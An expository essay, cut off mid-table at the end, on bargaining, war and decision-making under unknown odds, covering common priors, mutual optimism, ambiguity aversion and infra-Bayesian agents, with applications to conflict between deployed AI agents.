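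People with a common prior can disagree before they compare their probabilities. A rival with a false report may think the capability probably passed, while the holder knows it failed. But if each side trusts the other's reasoning, it should treat a different probability as a sign that the other has seen something it hasn't.

### Fearon on the odds of victory

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied this reasoning to political leaders. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally a settlement that both would prefer to war, but they can fail to see it when both are optimistic about winning. If the holder and the rival each see an 80% chance of winning 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, each expects a net 70 units from the contest. No division of the 100 units gives both of them that much.

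Fearon considers three reasons why two sides' estimates of their chances of winning might add up to more than 100%. Emotion may bias the leaders, who might believe that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts may reach different conclusions because war is so complex. Or each side may have secrets. Following Harsanyi, Fearon argues that only secrets can explain disagreement between fully rational leaders, since rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. He finds it "entirely plausible" that complexity also produces disagreement, but he classes this as bounded rationality, meaning that the analysts differ in their ability to reason through a hard problem.

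Secrets only partly explain why rivals go to war. Each side knows that the other has secrets too, so it should distrust its own estimate, and both could avoid a war that would hurt them by pooling what they know. Fearon argues that each side also has reasons to bluff or to hide things. A reputation for strength may win it better terms, and an opponent that learns its war plans may counter those plans.

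His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew more than any European government about how well their relatively untested army could fight. This supports Fearon's account of what the Japanese knew, but it doesn't fully explain the Russians' confidence, because the Russians knew they were facing a relatively untested army and should have been less sure of the result.

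Fearon also assumes that rational leaders know there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody's estimate matches it. That goes further than assuming a common prior. De Finetti denied that such true probabilities exist, and Knight would have asked how anyone could measure one without a record of similar wars.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

Fey and Ramsay argue that, under certain conditions, mutual optimism will not cause rational states with a common prior to fight. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1, the player with the lower number loses 1, and each also pays a small fee. If either refuses, both get nothing.

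If Alice rolls a 4, she will beat three of the six possible numbers and lose to only two, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob will refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice can at best tie and should refuse. Bob can work this out, so he will refuse with a 4 as well. Now a 5 can at best tie, so both will refuse with a 5. Only sixes are left, and they would tie and cost both players the fee, so nobody ever plays.

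In the same way, a state that sees its opponent willing to fight should infer that the opponent has favorable information of its own. Fey and Ramsay prove that two states with a common prior that reason correctly will not go to war if war requires both to choose it and either can obtain a settlement instead. The proof resembles Aumann's. Across all the situations in which war breaks out, both sides would have to expect more from fighting than from settling. They cannot, because their chances of winning add up to 100%, their shares of the settlement add up to the whole prize, and fighting has a cost.

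Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that states usually can't impose peace on an opponent that prefers to fight. In their model, one side makes a final offer, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the holder's capability has either a 60% or a 20% chance of working, and only the holder knows which. The holder would accept an offer of 50 in either case, but would accept 10 only if the capability is weak. If the rival thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the capability is weak, it does better on average by offering 10, but this leads to war if the capability is strong. Slantchev and Tarar count such a war as the result of mutual optimism.

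Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that only one side in this model has private information, and that the other side's optimism is about its offer. They show that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as mutual optimism. Both teams accept that private information can lead rational states to war, so a common prior does not guarantee peace.

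Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that the common prior is critical to their original result. Suppose the holder and the rival share all their information but have different priors, and each gives itself an 80% chance of winning. Each already knows the other's opinion, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight, and the reasoning in the dice game never starts. Fey and Ramsay also show that a game between rational players with different priors is equivalent to one between players who share a prior but make mistakes in processing information. They regard the choice between these descriptions as largely a matter of taste, but it matters to anyone advising the players, because only the second implies that somebody has made a mistake.

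### Kirshner's objection

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner (2023) rejects the premise that rational people with the same information must agree. In *Classical Realism in World Politics*, he argues that thoughtful experts who study identical information routinely reach very different probabilities because they have different ideas about what causes what. Leaders don't know exactly how the world works, so they must guess the consequences of their choices. Kirshner considers this to be uncertainty in Knight's and Keynes's sense.

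Kirshner traces Fearon's premise to the theory of rational expectations in economics. In that theory, as the economist Thomas Sargent put it, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Fearon's argument about shared information requires only that two leaders start from the same prior, even if it is wrong. Leaders who held competing theories of war would not start from the same prior.

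Fearon and Kirshner both accept that analysts with the same facts can disagree. They differ mainly over whether to call those analysts rational. Kirshner calls people rational if they know what they want, can rank their options and choose consistently given what they know. Fearon also requires fully rational people to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

President Obama's advisers disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was in the compound, though they had presumably seen much the same intelligence. A defender of the common prior could say that they still had different information, because their educations and careers differed. But no two people have identical information in this broad sense, so the claim becomes almost impossible to test. It also becomes less useful for preventing wars, because two governments can exchange intelligence files but not the experience that leads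 their analysts to read those files differently.

### Different priors, each of them precise

Kirshner's evidence suggests that the experts do not share a prior, but it does not show that any of them lacks a precise one. Savage's axioms apply to one agent at a time, so a holder that assigns its capability a 40% chance and a rival that assigns it 70% can both satisfy every axiom.

A broker could profit from their disagreement. The broker pays the holder 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the capability works, and sells the rival an identical ticket for 0.65. Each of them expects to gain 0.05, but the broker makes 0.20 whatever happens. Neither side has accepted a sure loss, since each would gain in one of the two outcomes, but together they are certain to lose. A war between optimists has the same structure. Each expects to do better by fighting, although both can be sure that the war will leave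 them 20 units worse off in total.

This middle position also explains why precedent matters. A long record of uses would probably bring the two sides' estimates together, but nothing has done so before the first use, even if each side has a precise prior.

To argue against precise priors, Kirshner would need evidence about individual experts, such as one who prefers known odds to unknown ones, as Ellsberg described. He could also argue that an expert who sees equally competent colleagues reach other figures has no good reason to favor their own. That would support holding a set of priors, but the argument depends on what the evidence justifies, and disagreement among experts is not enough to establish it.

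### A threat between AI agents

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers what might happen when different developers deploy AI agents that have to interact. Many priors may be reasonable, and nothing ensures that separately built agents will share one. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with an example of a threat.

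A threatener demands resources from a target and says it will do something terrible if the target refuses. The target doesn't know whether this threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding and 100 if the threat were carried out. If the target's credence that the threat is real is c, refusing has an expected loss of 100c, so the target should yield only if c is above 0.1.

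A threatener that can commit to carrying out its threat will do so only if it expects the target to yield, since carrying out the threat is bad for both. Its decision depends on what it thinks the target believes.

| Threatener's estimate of the target's credence | Target's actual credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | The target yields and loses 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The threatener makes no threat |
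| 0.05 | 0.30 | The threatener makes no threat |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | The threatener carries out its threat, and the target loses 100 |

In the last case, the target refuses because its expected loss from refusing is 5, while yielding would mean a certain loss of 10. The threatener has already bound itself, so it carries out the threat. Each agent has made the best choice given its beliefs, and neither needs to be incoherent. The difference between 0.30 and 0.05 matters because they lie on opposite sides of 0.1. Had the figures been 0.90 and 0.20, the target would have yielded.

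With a common prior, the threatener would know the target's credence and, in this model, would never have to carry out a threat. It could still extort 10 from the target, so a common prior prevents the worst outcome but does not fully protect the target. Asking the target for its credence would not help much, because the target has a reason to understate it.

Clifton suggests that developers could build a single agent together or coordinate on the design of separate ones. Failing that, they could agree on a procedure for their agents to use when the stakes are high. The agents might, for example, adopt whichever credence best fits the data both have seen, by a standard the developers chose beforehand. But two hypotheses about an opponent's motives can fit the same data equally well, as with the ultimatum game, and the standard would then need another way to choose between them.

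### Would more intelligent agents agree?

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that capable agents might not solve this problem themselves. Torges imagines a superintelligent Kennedy facing a superintelligent Khrushchev in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and doubts that their intelligence would have guaranteed a peaceful outcome. If many priors are reasonable, a better reasoner still has no rule for choosing among them.

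An AI agent's prior may depend on the random numbers used to initialize its neural network, or on which other agents it happened to meet in training. The random numbers make a common prior harder to defend. A difference in people's upbringing can count as a difference in information, because upbringing arguably provides information about the world. The random numbers provide no information about anything outside the network, so two agents that differ only in those numbers have the same evidence but may still have different beliefs.

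The agents could try to agree on a prior when they meet, but the choice would favor one of them. The target in Clifton's example would prefer a common credence of 0.05, at which nobody threatens it, while the threatener would prefer 0.30. They would have to bargain over the prior, and could fail for the same reasons as before. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Developers may find it easier to agree in advance, because they know less about which prior would favor their own system.

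Torges's argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but not how often capable agents would fail to agree. He accepts that many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to settle on a shared standard through discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents. As a human parallel, he cites research on the ultimatum game, in which average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48% of the pot, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. This suggests that people learn different bargaining habits from their surroundings, though these may reflect different ideas of fairness rather than different priors.

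In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees with Clifton's post that these problems are hard, but he describes them more simply. He says an agent's best choice depends heavily on who its partner is, and the agent may do arbitrarily badly if it misunderstands that partner. This description also covers mistakes that a shared prior would not prevent. The threatener would have made the same mistake if the target's low credence had come from unusual evidence or bad reasoning.

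Shah's description also suggests a different precaution. Each agent could allow for the possibility that it has misjudged the other. Suppose the threatener would gain 10 if the target yielded and lose 100 if it had to carry out its threat. It should make the threat only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 1 in 11. A threatener that allowed a 20% chance that it had misread the target would therefore not make the threat, but it would still do so if it stood to lose only 20 by carrying it out.

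## Bargaining and first strikes when the odds are unknown

The threatener carried out its threat because it had misjudged the target's beliefs. To isolate the effect of unknown odds, suppose instead that the holder and the rival know each other's beliefs and are unsure only about who would win a war.

### Dividing 100 units under the threat of war

Fearon gives an example in which two sides have to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20, and the winner takes the whole prize. If both sides think they are equally likely to win, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Any split that gives each side between $30 and $70 is then at least as good as war for both. This interval, called the bargaining range, is $40 wide because war would cost the two sides $40 in total.

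Disagreement about the odds narrows the range of possible settlements. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, war is worth 45 to each, and they can still settle. At 0.8 each, war is worth 60 to each and they cannot settle, like the two optimists described earlier. With these costs, they can settle as long as their estimates total at most 1.4.

Suppose both sides accept only that the holder's chance is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The rival's chance then has the same limits, and war is worth between 0 and 60 to each side. Fearon does not discuss this case, so these figures are only an illustration. Under the maxmin rule, each side values war at 0 and will accept any split. If each side instead weights the best case by w and the worst case by 1 − w, war is worth 60w to each. Together they demand 120w, which is more than 100 once w exceeds 5/6.

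| Beliefs and rule | Value of war to each side | Holder's share in splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Both put the holder's chance at 0.5 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| Each puts its own chance at 0.8 | 60 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.8, maxmin | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| 0.2 to 0.8, smooth model (equal weights on the two ends, square root) | 15 | 15 to 85 |
| 0.2 to 0.8, half the weight on the best case | 30 | 30 to 70 |
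| 0.2 to 0.8, nine-tenths of the weight on the best case | 54 | none |

So unknown odds can make war less likely or more likely, depending on each side's attitude to them. Most people in Dembo and colleagues' experiment put slightly more weight on the worst case than on the best. At w = 0.45, war is worth 27 to each side, and the range is only a little wider than with known odds of one-half.

Under Bewley's rule, an agent keeps to the status quo unless another option is better under every prior, so the outcome depends on the status quo from which the two sides start. Two sides living under an even split will keep it, because neither finds war better under every prior. But if they are already committed to war, each will accept a settlement only if it gets more than 60 units, and they cannot both get that.

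The maxmin rule makes peace easy to reach but leaves an agent open to exploitation. A rival that puts the odds at one-half and knows that the agent uses maxmin can offer a single unit, and the agent will accept.

For a Bayesian with no risk aversion, a wide prior that averages one-half makes war worth 30, just as known odds of one-half would. On this view, unknown odds cause war only if they lead the two sides to different estimates. The online essay *Ambiguity causes conflict* makes this argument and attributes many such differences to unclear commitments. Before 1914, for example, Britain kept its relationship with France deliberately vague, and German leaders thought British intervention less likely than the French did. One reader of the essay suggests new weapons as another source of doubt. Germany could not match the British fleet in battleships, so it invested in submarines without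 knowing how well they would work.

### When one side learns the odds before it replies

The width of a Bayesian's prior does matter if the odds become clearer between the offer and the reply. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) models a government that proposes how to divide a country's resources with a rebel group. The rebels' military strength then changes by a random amount. Both sides see the change, and either can go to war. The government is indifferent to risk. It knows from the start how probable each change is, so it faces risk in Knight's sense.

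A simplified version with the earlier numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the holder makes an offer it cannot withdraw, and both sides then learn whether the rival's chance of winning is low or high, with each equally likely. As in Slantchev and Tarar's model, the holder can offer enough to satisfy a strong rival or gamble on a low offer that only a weak one will accept.

| Rival's chance of winning | Safe offer | Holder keeps | Low offer | Holder's average payoff from the low offer |
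|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

The average odds are the same in both rows, but the holder does better with the safe offer in the first row and prefers the low offer in the second, even though that offer leads to war half the time. A maxmin holder would make the safe offer in the second row too, because the safe offer guarantees it 40 and the low offer could leave it with nothing.

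Taylor's full model has the same pattern. While uncertainty is low, the government offers the rebels enough to guarantee peace, and their share grows as uncertainty increases. Above some level, the government starts to risk war, and further uncertainty shrinks the rebels' share and makes war more likely. The government can also go back on its offer if the rebels turn out to be weak, so beyond a critical level of uncertainty no split can guarantee peace. If war destroys 30% of the resources and the two sides start out equally strong, uncertainty passes that level when the change in strength could give either side more than about a 71% chance of winning.

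The two sides in Taylor's model always have the same information. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), the side receiving an offer can secretly pay to find out its own strength, for example through a weapons test. The test is especially attractive when the offer exactly matches what war is worth to an uninformed receiver. Suppose the receiver's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, war is worth 30 to it on average, and it expects an offer of 30. If a test shows that it is strong, it can fight for an expected 60, and otherwise it can accept the 30. The test therefore adds 15 units on average, so the receiver will pay up to that much for it.

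Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive. If learning costs too much, nobody does it and the two sides settle. They also find that more uncertainty about who would win leads to more war, although more uncertainty about a side's private costs of fighting can lead to less. In both of these models, agents with precise priors fight because the odds are uncertain, so a link between uncertainty and war would not show that Knight or Keynes was right.

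### Striking first

An untested capability may work best as a surprise. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone.

With the same prize and costs, let f be the holder's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if the rival strikes first. The holder will respect a settlement only if its share is at least 100f − 20, and the rival only if its own share is at least 100(1 − s) − 20. By Fearon's condition, no split satisfies both if f − s exceeds 0.4, the total cost of war as a fraction of the prize.

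Suppose the holder knows only that f is between 0.4 and 0.8 and that s is between 0.1 and 0.5. At the midpoints, 0.6 and 0.3, both sides would respect a settlement that gave the holder between 40 and 50 units. At 0.8 and 0.1, at least one side would break any settlement. The holder therefore cannot tell whether a stable peace is possible.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the two sides have settled on 50 units each and that the rival will attack with probability q if the holder waits. Striking first is worth between 20 and 60 to the holder, and being struck first is worth between −10 and 30. A Bayesian holder who uses the midpoints values striking at 40 and waiting at 50(1 − q) + 10q = 50 − 40q, so it strikes if q is above 0.25.

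A maxmin holder may know only that q, the chance of attack, is between 0 and an upper bound Q. Striking is worth at least 20. Waiting is worth least when the chance of attack is Q and the odds afterward are at their worst, which gives 50(1 − Q) − 10Q = 50 − 60Q. The holder therefore strikes if Q is above 0.5, even though the rival may have no intention of attacking.

These thresholds combine two opposing effects of caution. Doubt about whether its own strike would succeed makes a maxmin holder less willing to strike, while doubt about the rival's intentions makes it more willing. The table shows the two effects separately. In the last two rows, the Bayesian puts the chance of attack at the midpoint between 0 and Q.

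| What the holder does not know | A Bayesian strikes if | A maxmin holder strikes if |
|---|---|---|
| Only the odds of winning | q is above 0.25 | q is above 0.5 |
| Only the chance of attack | Q is above 0.5 | Q is above 0.25 |
| Both | Q is above 0.5 | Q is above 0.5 |

With these numbers, the two effects happen to cancel out when the holder knows neither, but they don't if the Bayesian's estimate is not the midpoint. Suppose the holder's best guess is a 10% chance of attack, but one adviser says 60% and the holder cannot dismiss that figure. A Bayesian who sticks to the best guess will wait, while a maxmin holder will strike because of the adviser's estimate. Under Bewley's rule, a holder at peace would wait in all of these cases, since waiting is better than striking under at least some of its priors.

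It is therefore not enough to advise a side considering a first strike to be cautious when the odds are unknown. That side also needs to know whether to worry more about its own attack failing or about its rival attacking.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more plausible that such an advantage narrows the range of stable settlements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous. The 1914 example is less reassuring for a new capability, because the two sides have not yet lived at peace with it.

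### Fear of the other side's fear

The economists Baliga and Sjostrom use the term "Hobbesian trap" for a situation in which a side attacks only because it expects to be attacked. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling investigated whether small initial fears could grow between two rational players because each fears the other's fear.

Suppose each side may be one of three kinds, and neither knows which kind the other is. A side has a 10% chance of being the kind that always attacks, and a 20% chance of being the nervous kind, which attacks if it sees more than a 5% chance of being attacked. Otherwise it is like the Bayesian holder and attacks only if it sees more than a 25% chance. The first kind alone makes the chance of being attacked 10%, which is enough to make the nervous kind attack. That raises the chance to 30%, so the third kind attacks too. If only 10% of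 sides were nervous, the chance would rise only to 20%, and the third kind would not attack.

Whether war breaks out here depends on how common nervous opponents are, and two sides with no history of similar confrontations have little evidence of this. A side that uses maxmin and considers both figures possible must allow that an attack could be certain, so it will strike. A Bayesian must assign each figure a probability, and whether it strikes depends on those probabilities.

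Sides that are pessimistic about war can also convince themselves to start one. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, give an example in which each side is equally likely to be type A, B or C and knows only its own type. Types A and B win 65% of the time against type C, and every other pairing is even. Suppose each side has 50 units and war costs each side 10. A type A side expects to win 55% of the time, so war is worth 45 to it, less than the 50 it keeps in peace. As long as no type attacks, neither side has a reason to start a war.

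But there is a second equilibrium, in which types A and B both attack. A type A side will then be at war with any A or B whatever it does, so its choice matters only against type C. War against C is worth 65 − 10 = 55, so it attacks. The beliefs about strength are precise and the same in both equilibria. Which equilibrium occurs depends on each side's prior over what the other will do, and coherence permits either prior.

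### Third parties that nobody has seen

The calculations so far assume only two sides. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that has found another one nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive as long as possible, and it can never be sure that no one else is nearby. Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of this choice, ten of which assume a fixed list of players.

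Dam calculates how much probability the agent can give to interference by someone unseen before the argument for its preferred choice may fail. In the main example, the other agent is known to be hostile and will attack in every later period. If nobody interferes, the agent's expected survival over three periods is 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of about 0.72. In the worst case, interference could make striking nearly 0.9 periods worse than doing nothing. Striking is therefore the better choice as long as the agent gives interference a probability of at most 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5%.

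Above that threshold, some belief favors doing nothing. For example, an unseen agent might destroy the hostile agent anyway, then attack the deciding agent if it had struck and help it if it had not. The threshold is below one-half for every choice in Dam's model, unless the deciding agent knows that all its other choices would destroy it. For a strike, the threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead, reaching about 4% when it considers two hundred later periods.

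Dam's result tests how robust an argument is, and does not show that striking is a mistake. The belief that reverses the choice is contrived, and an agent with any evidence about how third parties behave could reject it. The holder can use the threshold, like the earlier calculation of how bad an unlisted outcome would have to be, to see how much its decision depends on possibilities it has not considered. A holder that wants to strike because it is sure the rival is hostile still needs some reason to think that interference is unlikely.

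### Evidence from past conflicts

Bas and Schub (2016) report in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states fight less, on average, when the outcome of a war is harder to predict. Their measure of uncertainty depends on how power is distributed among all the states that might join the war. It is highest when many states are about equally strong, since any of them could change the result. They compared this measure with records of military disputes, allowing for factors such as distance, alliances and type of government.

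Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* reports that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty across the international system lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%, a drop of just over a third. In a separate analysis, the same change lowered the expected number of new conflicts per year from around 11 to less than 1, a drop of more than nine-tenths. When Bas and Schub measured uncertainty within regions, the expected number of conflicts fell to about a quarter, but in some versions the link with the probability of conflict was not statistically significant. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on how one measures it.

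Chicago Policy Review describes this as ambiguity-averse behavior, but Bas and Schub did not test that. They measured how unpredictable the outcome was given the distribution of power, not whether leaders lacked probabilities. Ordinary risk aversion would produce the same pattern. As Fearon notes, two risk-averse sides would prefer some settlements to war even if fighting cost nothing.

Evidence about an unproven weapon suggests the opposite. In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) studied what happened in Europe after the Ottomans used cannons to breach the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Cannons had existed for more than a century, but many Europeans still thought good walls could withstand them, so attackers and defenders could disagree about how a siege would end. News of the city's fall reached some places earlier than others. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges from 1443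 to 1463 and used the cost of travel from Constantinople to estimate how early each church district heard the news.

Districts one standard deviation closer had about 0.9 fewer sieges over the next five years. The effect was strongest just after 1453 and then faded, as one would expect if the news eventually reached everyone. Tchaouchev acknowledges that siege rates in nearer and farther districts may already have been diverging before 1453, although a year-by-year test found little sign of this.

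Under the maxmin rule, doubt about cannons would have made both sides cautious, so removing it should not have reduced the number of sieges. The reduction fits better with the view that untested weapons cause fighting by leading the two sides to different estimates. It is also compatible with Bas and Schub's view, because two sides can agree that an outcome is hard to predict.

Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders' certainty about an opponent's strength promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can promote war when it does not. The offers in the earlier table show why. If the rival's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.6, a holder that knows both are possible will offer 40 and avoid war. A holder that is wrongly certain the chance is 0.5 will offer 30, and a rival whose chance is 0.6 will fight.

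To test the argument, Schub used about 850 texts from declassified American documents on 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when the United States could have used force. He measured certainty by the words officials used. He expected unjustified certainty to be more common when the State Department had little part in the discussion or the president had no combat experience. In both situations, greater certainty could go with a higher probability of conflict, a relationship significantly different from that in other cases (p < 0.05). But the sample is small and covers one country, and Schub inferred whether officials' certainty was justified from who took part, rather than measuring it directly.

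*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that officials from NATO allies and partners were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Overconfidence this large could prevent a settlement. Two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 90% could not agree on a split of the 100 units, but they could if each put it at 57%.

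The survey mostly asked for quick judgments about current facts, so it may overstate the errors in a carefully considered war plan. The article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. But it notes that leaders often decide without such analysis, as when senior members of the George W. Bush administration assumed that American forces could easily stabilize Iraq.

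## What each view predicts about capable AI agents

AI agents are good subjects for testing whether choices always fit a precise prior, because researchers can make them repeat a decision 50 times with one detail changed. Nobody can do this with a president. Researchers can copy an agent, start the copies from different positions and tell each copy more or less about the odds.

### Tests that separate the views

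Suppose an agent can win 30 units by betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. For each bet, researchers ask for the agent's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it considers as good as the bet. An agent with a precise prior may value a bet on red less in the unknown urn than in the known one because it thinks red is scarce there, but it must then value a bet on black more in the unknown urn. No single prior fits an agent that values both bets less in the unknown urn, however risk-averse it is. The difference in certainty equivalents is the amount such an agent would pay to avoid unknown odds.

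A test of Bewley's rule needs two copies of the agent with the same evidence. One copy starts out committed to using the holder's capability, the other starts out with the settlement of 35 units, and researchers offer each the chance to switch to the other option. If the evidence is consistent with every probability of success from 20% to 60%, copies that follow Bewley's rule will both keep what they have. Copies with a precise prior should end up with the same option, unless they are indifferent between the two. Raising the settlement to 36 would break that tie, but copies that follow Bewley's rule would still keep what they have.

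| Test | Agent with a precise prior | Agent with a set of priors |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on both colors of the unknown urn | Cannot value both below the known urn | Values both below the known urn (maxmin) |
| A swap offered to copies with different starting points | Both copies end up with the same option | Each copy keeps what it has (Bewley's rule) |
| Free information that no rival can see | Has no reason to refuse it | May refuse it (maxmin) |
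| Less evidence, same average probability, nothing more to learn | Makes the same choice | Becomes more cautious (maxmin) |

A careless agent could also produce some of these patterns, so the tests need a comparison with known odds, where a careless agent would make just as many mistakes. The budget experiment that Dembo and colleagues analyzed includes one and would work for AI agents almost unchanged.

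If departures from a precise prior are mistakes, they should fade as agents become more capable, regardless of how much data the agents have. If Keynes was right that some evidence supports no particular numerical probability, a very capable agent should behave like a Bayesian where it has plenty of data, but might still depart from a precise prior where it has little.

### Would training remove exploitable choices?

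The case for expecting capable agents to be Bayesian starts from the sure-loss argument. An agent that others can exploit will lose resources to its competitors, and its owner will repair or replace it. Training can have the same effect faster. A developer who rewards an agent for its total payoff reinforces whatever raised that payoff, so habits that give money away should disappear. After enough competition and training, the argument goes, the remaining agents will satisfy axioms like Savage's and act as if they had precise priors.

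Developers can also train for coherence directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a method for training a model to act on the explicit utilities it is given, worded in various ways, without changing its beliefs. A separate check identifies decisions for which a necessary utility is missing. The check addresses missing information about what the user wants, but an agent can also lack grounds for assigning a probability.

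The main reply is that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Suppose an agent has no preference between using its capability to fight and accepting a settlement of either 35 or 34. Someone could persuade it to swap the settlement of 35 for a plan to fight, and then swap that plan for the settlement of 34, leaving it with one unit less for certain. The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse, under all its priors, than one it has already given up. Under Bewley's rule, it would not have made even the first swap.

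The policy requires the agent to remember its past choices and give them weight. Elga doubted that rationality could require this, but the selection argument does not depend on what rationality requires. Training that penalizes sure losses would favor a Bayesian agent and an agent with this policy equally, so it gives no reason to expect only Bayesian agents.

Incomplete preferences can be hard to detect from an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent plans ahead and rejects any plan if another is better under every prior in its set. If the agent can randomize, and its set includes all mixtures of its priors, then its plan is best under at least one of them. An observer who watches a single agent can therefore always find a precise prior that fits its choices. To detect the incompleteness, the observer has to compare copies of the agent, because a second copy with the same evidence might follow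 a plan that fits a different prior.

Training also removes only the losses that occur during training. An agent that has practiced a task millions of times has frequencies to learn from, and the highest-scoring agent will act like a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of practice tasks. Like the evolutionary argument that Gilboa and colleagues criticized, this gives little evidence about how an agent would handle the first use of a new weapon. Because the developers chose the tasks, the agent's prior also comes partly from them.

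### How an infra-Bayesian agent works

Researchers can design an agent to handle Knightian uncertainty instead of waiting to see what training produces. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the framework of infra-Bayesianism for this. It is a version of the maxmin rule with a different way of updating. Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent based on it.

The agent's beliefs consist of a set of weighted measures. Each one contains an ordinary probability assignment, a weight λ that scales it and a fixed amount b called the offset. If μ is the probability assignment and f gives the payoff of a plan in each possible history, the measure values the plan at

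λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

Before the agent has seen anything, λ can be 1 and b can be 0, and the value is then just the expected payoff.

The agent then applies the maxmin rule to these values, so it judges each plan by its worst case. It averages two hypotheses into one measure, as a Bayesian would, if it has grounds for weighting them, and otherwise keeps them as separate members of the set. When the set contains only one measure, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four simple problems, and their agent's choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

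Infra-Bayesianism has an unusual update rule. When a Bayesian agent learns that something did not happen, it removes that possibility and rescales the remaining probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent also removes the possibility, but first calculates the possibility's expected payoff under each measure and adds that amount to the measure's offset.

Ellsberg's three-color urn shows why this matters. The agent plans to bet on black or yellow for a prize of 100, and then hears that the ball is not yellow. A maxmin agent that uses Bayes' rule switches to red at this point. Let k be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − k. The infra-Bayesian agent adds 100 × (2/3 − k) to each measure's offset, which is what that measure expected to win from yellow. The remaining choice then looks like this:

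| Choice after hearing "not yellow" | Value under each measure | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 100k + 100(2/3 − k) = 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Red | 33.3 + 100(2/3 − k) | 33.3 |

The agent sticks with black, as it planned. A final step rescales the numbers without changing their order. Because the agent does not expect to abandon its plan, it has no reason to pay to avoid the information.

The drawback is the sensitivity to irrelevant facts that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to. If yellow paid nothing, the offsets would be zero and the agent would choose red. This also provides a good test, since an infra-Bayesian agent should accept free information, but its choice should depend on what the excluded outcome would have paid.

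### The bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. In one problem, the chance of a reward of 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, can change both chances before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the arm with the higher range, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4.

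Some of the Bayesian agents did worse, but Aryal and colleagues had given them priors that were certain of one extreme case. They concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the two ranges would choose the same arm as their agent, since that arm's average chance is 0.6 and the other's is 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns in this problem. If the chances stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 forever, it would keep pulling the worse arm and lose an average of 0.3 per round compared with the better one. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile process could be making the other arm look attractive.

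A second problem contains a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only possible rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with "greedy" Bayesians, which always pull the arm that currently looks best. Regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.

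| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
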